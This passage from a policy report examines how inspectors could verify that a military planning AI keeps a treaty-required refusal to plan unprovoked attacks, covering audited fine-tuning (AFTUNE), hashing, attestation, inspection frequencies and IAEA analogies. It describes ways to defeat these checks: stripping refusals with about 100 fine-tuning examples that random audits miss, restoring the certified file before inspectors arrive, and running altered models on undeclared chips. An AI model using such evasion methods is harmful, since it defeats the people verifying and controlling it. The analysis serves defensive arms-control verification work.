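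The provider first publishes a hash of the original model, and the customer supplies the training examples and settings. The provider then trains the model on ordinary chips. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few training steps. It records the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends hashes of those numbers to the customer.

Afterwards, the customer chooses blocks to check. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter, repeats the calculation for those blocks and compares the results with the record. Each block's output is the next block's input, so the blocks form a chain from the original model to the finished one. The customer can check this chain without seeing the weights. The same method can check that an answer came from the finished model.

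AFTUNE made fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model 18–36% slower and a 14-billion-weight Qwen model 11–28% slower. It stored 131 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 examples. Checking one block took 21 seconds to about two minutes.

If a dishonest provider's cheating affects *k* blocks and the customer checks a random share π of all blocks, the chance of catching the provider is roughly 1 − (1 − π)^*k*. The table gives Jin and colleagues' figures for the Llama model.

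| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples | 10%, only where examples enter | 97.8% |
| Swaps the whole model at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

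Removing a restraint takes so few harmful examples that random checks could easily miss them. If the model trains on 16 examples at each step and a block covers eight steps, 100 harmful examples fit into one block. Checking 20% of the blocks at random would have only a 20% chance of finding them. Inspectors should therefore check every block where examples enter the model, or every block. Updates to a planning model would often be small enough to make this practical, and the blocks can be checked in parallel.

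AFTUNE's customer chooses the fine-tuning examples and so knows what is in them. Under a treaty, the inspected state's general staff would choose them, and the inspectors would not know what they contained. The audit would confirm that the new model came from those examples, but not that the examples were harmless. To check that, the inspectors would have to read them or have a program that both sides trusted screen them inside the enclave.

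Jin and colleagues have released working code and tested it on real secure hardware, so AFTUNE is closer to use than the other two designs, at least for its original purpose. But they assume that the enclave is secure. That may be reasonable when the opponent is a cloud company with a reputation to protect, but a state would have the processor in its own building and an intelligence service that could attack it.

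A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust an enclave. It shows mathematically that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing anything else about it. Cankaya would switch to such proofs if they became practical, but they are still far too slow. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 extra minutes to prove the calculation behind a single token from a model with 13 billion weights. Ansari puts such proofs in a category that typically needs another five to ten years of research.

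### Approving an update

Suppose inspectors certified the planning model in January and recorded its hash. In March the staff wants to teach the model about a new aircraft. Before training, the staff gives the inspectors a hash of the training examples, so that it can't change them later without the inspectors noticing. The staff then fine-tunes the certified model with something like AFTUNE running, and the inspectors check the blocks.

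Any change to the file gives it a completely new hash, so the January certificate doesn't cover the updated version, even if the staff added only a few pages on the aircraft's range and fuel. The inspectors have to run the refusal tests again, preferably on both versions. If the new version passes, they add its hash to the approved list, and the chips or the sealed room can accept it. Until then the staff has to keep using the January version.

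The audit can't replace the new tests, because training on harmless examples can also weaken a restraint. But if the model failed those tests, the audit would help the inspectors work out why. A second, undeclared training run to remove the refusals would leave a gap in the chain between the January model and the new file. If there was no gap and the examples were harmless, the model probably lost its refusals by accident, and the staff could go back to the January version and try again.

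Cankaya gives two examples of rules that would fit this procedure. States would give an independent body a hash of every version saved during training, and would use a model, even internally, only after it had passed an agreed set of tests. The hash rule would help inspectors account for the versions a state keeps from before it added the restraint. But a hash can't show that the state has deleted a version or stopped using it, and nobody can check the hash of a version that the state never reported.

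The staff could avoid some of this work by giving the model the aircraft's manual to read when needed, instead of changing the weights. The hash and certificate would then stay the same. This wouldn't work for every update, because some skills need training, but it would be a good way to handle facts that change often.

### When the fine-tuner also runs the computers

Ansari examined 20 ways of governing AI models in use, including attestation, filters on answers and limits on how much a customer can use a model. The study rates each against opponents of low, medium and high capability in four roles. The two roles that matter most here are the fine-tuner, who changes a model, and the deployer, who runs it for others.

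Attestation works fairly well against a fine-tuner. A retrained model may get past safeguards that depend on its behaviour, but if it has to run on attested machines, they will show that its hash differs from the inspected model's. Ansari rates attestation as adequate against a fine-tuner of medium capability and partial against the others.

Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms as inadequate against a highly capable deployer, such as a state, and three as partial: attestation, usage limits, and digital signatures on the instructions a model sends to other software. Most of the 17 fail because they depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the computers. Attestation is only partial because a state might be able to steal or compromise the keys that the chips use to sign their statements.

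The other two, usage limits and digital signatures, may be even less effective than that suggests against a general staff with its own data centre. Usage limits work when a deployer needs a commercial platform to reach many customers, which a planning staff doesn't. The digital signatures come from the company that provides the model, so a state that built its own model would sign for itself.

Attestation works against a fine-tuner because somebody else runs the machines and has no reason to help hide the change. When a general staff retrains its own planning model, it is both the fine-tuner and the deployer. It controls the weights, the chips, the building and the people who work there, so it can try to defeat the attestation or run the retrained model on a machine that has none. The rating for a medium-capability fine-tuner is therefore weak evidence about a state, which is highly capable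 and doesn't have to run its altered model on anyone else's computers.

Ansari's ratings are judgements rather than the results of attacks on real systems. A second person independently rated how close seven of the mechanisms were to use and agreed exactly on five, but did not check how well they would withstand a state. The study also focuses on commercial providers, and rates attestation as it might work once they offer it. A treaty could provide things that a provider does not, such as guards, sealed rooms and a rival's own monitoring equipment. Cankaya's design relies on these, so it might do better against a state than the mechanisms in the study, but nobody has tested it against one.

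Ansari also rates reports of test results as adequate against fine-tuners, because a new test should reveal that a model has changed, but marks this rating for reconsideration. A highly capable opponent could refuse to run the test, change how the results are reported or test a different model. A state could likewise present a different model at a treaty inspection, so the resulting certificate has the same weakness unless something ties the tested file to the machines that use it.

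### Machines outside the seal

All these methods apply only to machines the inspectors know about. Attestation can show that every declared chip is running the certified model, and recomputation can show that the declared chips' answers came from it. But the state could run a retrained copy, or an earlier version without the restraint, on undeclared chips elsewhere, and neither method would detect it.

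Cankaya wants any cheating that escapes detection to be too small to matter. But a gap that is harmless in a treaty against large training runs could defeat a treaty that covers the planning model, because that model needs only a few hidden chips. Ansari notes that a model on a local machine with no network supervisor has no shared monitoring, and that the only technical fallback is to control the hardware. If every AI chip in the country had a guarantee processor, the processor could stop a hidden chip from running an unapproved model, but the chips that states already own don't have one.

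A seal would still make cheating harder. Most officers would work with the declared system, which is connected to the headquarters' maps, supply records and intelligence reports. To use a model without the restraint, a small group would have to set up a second system, supply it with the same information and keep it secret from colleagues and foreign intelligence services. A state preparing for war could do that, but a staff that merely found the refusals annoying probably wouldn't bother.

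## How long a certificate stays informative

A general staff that removed the restraint might need the altered model for only a week, long enough to produce one attack plan. Inspectors who discovered the change a month later would be too late for the discovery to be useful. How long after an inspection the certificate remains good evidence about the model in use therefore depends partly on how quickly inspectors would notice a change.

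The test that Mittelsteadt borrowed from Paul Nitze comes from Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes it in full. Under this test, the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and deny the other side the benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added a second criterion, that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

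### Removal, detection and response

Whether a treaty on the planning model could pass Nitze's test depends on how long three things take. The removal time is how long the staff needs to turn the certified model into one that will plan an unprovoked attack. The detection time runs from the moment the staff starts on the removal until rival states know about it. The response time is how long those states then need to take away the advantage. If the staff must use the altered model for *d* days to get what it wants, the treaty passes when

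detection time + response time < removal time + *d*

For missiles, the equivalent of the removal time is the time a state needs to build them, which is long. Removing an AI's restraint takes between a few minutes and an afternoon, so nearly all the time for detection and response has to come from *d*.

With missiles, the passage of time also helped the inspectors. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of his testimony, Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union could hide some missiles. But he argued that it could keep a militarily significant secret force only at great cost and risk, and that the force would become less and less reliable because nobody could test-fly the missiles. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, told the same committee that the Soviets might hide several weapons but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Neither point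 applies to the planning model, because a copied file doesn't deteriorate, the staff can test it unseen on an isolated computer, and one copy is enough.

It is less clear that an altered planning model would be militarily significant. Officers can plan an invasion without any model, so the alteration matters only to the extent that the model plans better or faster than they do. An invasion also needs troops and fuel near a border, and satellites would probably show those whether or not the model had been altered. The certificate matters more for attacks that need little visible preparation, such as cyberattacks or strikes by forces already on alert.

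### The chance of catching a week's misuse

A simple calculation shows how often inspectors would have to visit. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real treaty. Suppose inspectors arrive at random moments, *r* times a day on average, and on each visit have a chance *q* of recognising an altered model if the staff is using one. Over *d* days of use they can expect *rqd* successful visits. When visits are random, the chance of having none at all is exp(−*rqd*), so

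chance of catching the alteration = 1 − exp(−*rqd*)

With twelve inspections a year, *r* is 12/365, or about 0.033. If the staff uses the altered model for seven days and the inspectors always recognise it (*q* = 1), then *rqd* is 0.23 and the chance of catching it is about 21%. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance is about 11%. The table gives results for other periods at the same inspection rate.

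| Time in use | *q* = 1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 7 days | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| 30 days | 63% | 39% | 9% |
| 90 days | 95% | 77% | 26% |
| 1 year | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 70% |

Monthly inspections would therefore probably expose a state that dropped the restraint for good, but probably miss one that dropped it for a week. The chance of detection depends on the total time the unrestrained model is in use, so a staff that dropped the restraint in ten separate weeks would face a 90% chance of being caught at least once. Random inspections meet Baker's criterion much better than Nitze's.

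To have a 90% chance of catching a single week's misuse with *q* = 1, inspectors would need about 120 visits a year, or one every three days. Visiting on the same day each week would take fewer visits, and one would always fall within the week of misuse, but the staff could plan around them.

States have rarely accepted anything close to 120 visits a year. New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty, allowed each side up to ten inspections a year of one type of site and eight of another, according to a working paper on arms control by Ifft. A state that used all 18 on the planning model would have a 29% chance of catching a week's misuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). That averages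 between two and three per facility. But states have sometimes accepted much closer supervision. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

These figures also leave out the time rivals need to respond. If an effective response takes three days, inspectors have to find the altered model within the first four of its seven days in use. Twelve visits a year would then have only a 12% chance of finding it in time, and a 90% chance would take about 210 visits.

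The mathematics does not make 90% the right target. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in 1963 the Soviet leader Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed the inspections.

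### Why recognition can fail

The value of *q* depends first on how inspectors try to recognise an alteration. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and experts could check the measurement against an objective standard. The paper argues that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen, and that methods for examining a model's internals are not mature enough to convince all experts.

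That is a good reason to set *q* below 1 if inspectors judge the model by its behaviour. But a hash is as objective as a neutron count, so if inspectors could be sure they had hashed the file in use and everything that modifies it, *q* for an alteration would be close to 1.

It is difficult for inspectors to be sure that they are testing the file that was in use. If the staff can put the original file back before the inspectors reach the computer, *q* falls towards zero however good the inspectors' tests are. In the table, a *q* of 0.1 reduces the chance of catching a week's misuse to 2%. With *q* that low, 120 inspections a year would do no better than twelve perfect ones.

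Existing rules on notice would allow plenty of time for this. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, a state gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. The agency can make some routine inspections with no notice. When its inspectors are already working at a site, it can give two hours' notice of some extra visits to parts of that site, or less in exceptional cases. A computer can load a model in minutes, so even two hours' notice would be too long.

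The agency has a similar problem with nuclear material. Its glossary lists "borrowing", in which a state hides a theft by bringing in material from another facility for the duration of an inspection. One remedy is to inspect several facilities at the same time, since the same plutonium cannot be in two places at once. Simultaneous inspections would not catch a staff that had kept a copy of the certified model, because a file can be in any number of places.

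### Deadlines for nuclear material

The IAEA faced the same timing question decades ago, and based its answer on how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The table shows these estimates beside the detection goals in the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The goals applied to states where the agency had not yet concluded that there was no undeclared material, and could be longer for other states.

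| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

According to the glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time. By that rule, inspectors would have to detect a five-minute retraining within minutes. Even the fastest nuclear conversion takes about 2,000 times as long as that retraining.

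The same edition defines a 90% chance of detection as "high" and 20% as "low" when inspectors account for nuclear material. Twelve perfect inspections of the planning model would just reach the "low" level for detecting misuse that lasts a week. The comparison is loose because the agency's percentages describe how reliably inspectors find missing material, not whether they arrive in time.

Nuclear inspectors may not meet Nitze's test either. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) considers 7–10 days a reasonable estimate of the time needed to turn metal into bomb parts. He calculates that in 1945 American scientists made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He is puzzled that the IAEA's detection goal is a month, and adds that inspections are less frequent than the goals imply because the agency lacks resources and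 member states resist. Yet he thinks even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state, because the agency's staff would not have time to write their report and get it through the board to the UN Security Council.

Responses to breaches of the INF Treaty took much longer than that. Regular inspections ended in May 2001, and the United States became aware of a Russian violation only after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). It is uncertain whether continued inspections would have revealed it sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (October 2018) still described military responses that Washington had begun to consider. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. States have time to respond slowly to a missile programme that takes years, but not to a week of planning.

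### Reasons to want a certificate anyway

The calculation assumes a state determined to cheat, and many states might not be. A government could want the restraint for its own safety, since a model that will plan an invasion for any officer who asks also endangers the government. Such a state would gain nothing by removing the restraint, and its certificate could remain accurate for years without inspections.

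The American military's recent statements are not encouraging on this point. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, quotes Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense, as saying that the department will not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Fortune (2026) reports that he was criticizing Anthropic for the limits it wanted on military uses. In a memo quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Hegseth calls for models without usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". The word "lawful" would still allow limits set by a treaty, and generals might accept a limit from their own government that they would reject from a supplier. But the department sees some refusals as an obstacle even in ordinary times.

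People inside the state might also report a breach. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list whistleblowers among ten ways to detect secret data centres and training runs, and recommend rewards, legal protection and anonymous channels. As a precedent, they cite an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, in which three whistleblowers helped secure a $415 million settlement with the bank Merrill Lynch. They warn that a state could stop its employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular interviews as a partial solution.

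A certificate would help potential whistleblowers, because a technician who knew the certified hash could see that a computer was running something else without having to judge whether a plan was aggressive. But removing a restraint takes few people. One engineer could do the retraining, and Wasil and colleagues name small teams as a way to avoid leaks. An attack plan would still be of little use unless others at headquarters saw it.

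Information sometimes comes out indirectly. The United States first learned of Soviet-made SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. According to Hafemeister, the Soviet Union had not declared 72 of these missiles.

Even a small chance of exposure can deter a state if exposure is harmful enough to it. Roughly, cheating is worthwhile when the gain is greater than the loss from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. To deter the state, the loss has to be about five times the gain if the chance is 21%, but only slightly larger than the gain if the chance is 90%.

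Governments disagree about how large that loss is. Shortly before the INF Treaty was signed, the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank critical of its terms, complained in *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* that the United States had failed to react effectively to Soviet violations since 1961. The Soviet Union nevertheless destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and Hafemeister judges that the six definite violations in the president's 1993 report were not militarily significant. SIPRI's *Verification*, a Cold War study from a Swedish peace research institute, concluded that verification deters significant secret violations, but not minor stretching of the limits or self-serving readings of ambiguous terms. "Unprovoked" is very ambiguous, and a staff could describe almost any retraining as an attempt to reduce mistaken refusals.

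Finally, a certificate records that by a certain date the state had built a useful planning model with the restraint. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), a paper on military uses of large AI models, argues that sharing test results builds trust and helps states predict how a model is likely to behave. The certificate also gives inspectors a record to compare later versions with.

### The crisis problem

All these reasons are weakest in a crisis, when the certificate matters most. In ordinary times, a general staff has little use for a plan to attack its neighbour without provocation, so it leaves the restraint in place and the certificate is accurate, but rivals have little need of it. In a crisis, rivals start to depend on the certificate because they want to know whether the other side is preparing to strike first. The other side then has its strongest motive to remove the restraint, and it can do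 so in minutes.

A trained refusal constrains a state only as long as the state chooses to keep it. Limits on missiles have this weakness to a lesser degree, because a state that has destroyed its missiles can't rebuild them in the week of a crisis.

A long record of clean inspections does little to solve this. Ten years of good results show how the staff behaved when they had no reason to cheat. The record would be better evidence if it covered serious crises, but a treaty would have to survive several of them before anyone could conclude much from it.

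Deterrence also weakens when a government expects an attack. A loss five times the gain might be enough to deter it in peacetime, but it may now believe that its survival depends on striking first. The threat of sanctions or an embarrassing report would then have very little effect. An engineer who would have reported the retraining a year earlier might now see it as national defence.

Even a state with no plan to attack has reasons to keep inspectors out during a crisis. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose research Daley describes, argue that the access inspectors need can also reveal weaknesses for an adversary to exploit in a later crisis or war. A refusal would therefore be hard to interpret. For ten days in March 1990, the Soviet Union stopped American inspectors from X-raying missiles at a factory exit because it objected to their procedures. The two sides settled the matter, and Hafemeister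 doesn't consider it militarily significant. A ten-day dispute over access to the planning model would keep inspectors out for the whole week in the calculation.

Each side may also remove its own AI's restraint first, as a precaution, because it knows the other can do the same in an afternoon. Both certificates could then become worthless even if neither side wants a war.

No state has certified a planning model, so this argument rests on incentives rather than experience. Some governments might keep the restraint in a crisis because they feared their own officers would drag them into a war, but their rivals could not tell this from the certificate.

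### Four arrangements

How much a treaty can do about this depends on what happens after the first inspection. The table compares four arrangements, using the same invented figures of twelve visits a year and seven days of misuse. It assumes that the equipment works and the staff uses the altered model on a computer the inspectors know about. If the staff uses a hidden computer, the chance of detection is zero in every row.

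| Arrangement | Shelf life of a clean result | Chance of catching the misuse during the seven days |
|---|---|---|
| One inspection | Until the staff has a reason to change the model | 0% |
| Random inspections | The same after each visit, but a series of clean visits makes long misuse unlikely | 21% at best, and near zero if the staff can restore the file first |
| Sealed files, with random visits | Until the next visit | About 21%, and a later visit should still reveal the broken seal |
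| Continuous attestation | Until the next check, perhaps an hour later | Close to 100% |

How long a certificate from a single inspection stays informative depends entirely on the state's intentions. It could be ten years or one afternoon, and rivals can't tell which from the certificate.

Random inspections limit how long misuse could go unnoticed. With twelve visits a year and *q* = 1, staff who abandoned the restraint would have a 90% chance of being caught within 70 days. With *q* = 0.5, it would take 140 days to reach the same chance. A clean record would therefore be reasonable evidence that the staff hadn't abandoned the restraint months ago, but very weak evidence that they hadn't done so in the past week.

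Sealing the file and the machine does not change how often inspectors come, but it helps with the problem of advance notice. Staff who know a visit is coming can put the original model back in minutes, but they cannot restore a good seal once they have broken it. The IAEA already treats a detached or damaged seal as a possible sign of diversion. Inspectors would eventually learn of nearly every breach on a sealed machine, on average about a month after it happened. That is too late to meet Nitze's test, but it would still help deter breaches because staff could no longer expect to escape exposure.

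Sealing works best for a model that seldom changes, and military models may change often. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an American strategy memo calls for using the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A headquarters that followed this policy would have to break its seals for each new model, even if everyone was honest.

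Continuous attestation is the only one of the four that could detect a week's misuse within the week. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, drawing on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, similarly recommend that AI treaties in general use continuous monitoring as the main source of evidence, with on-site inspections as a backstop. They also want some inspections to start automatically when monitoring detects an anomaly, because states have tended not to request a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. Their proposal mainly concerns monitoring computing, through sources such as data on power grids and chip exports, so it doesn't show that attestation of a particular model would work.

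With attestation, rivals would also know within the hour if a state disconnected the system during a crisis, whereas a state under random inspection can remove a restraint without giving any sign. The state might say, perhaps truthfully, that it was protecting its headquarters from espionage, but rivals would still know that they could no longer rely on the certificate.

Rivals would then have to decide how to use the time they had gained. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". He wants states to agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. Those might deter a breach in peacetime, but they would not stop an attack planned for the following week. The rivals' fastest response would be to put their own forces on alert. If the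 failed check was caused by a hardware fault or a botched update, they would have made the crisis worse for nothing.
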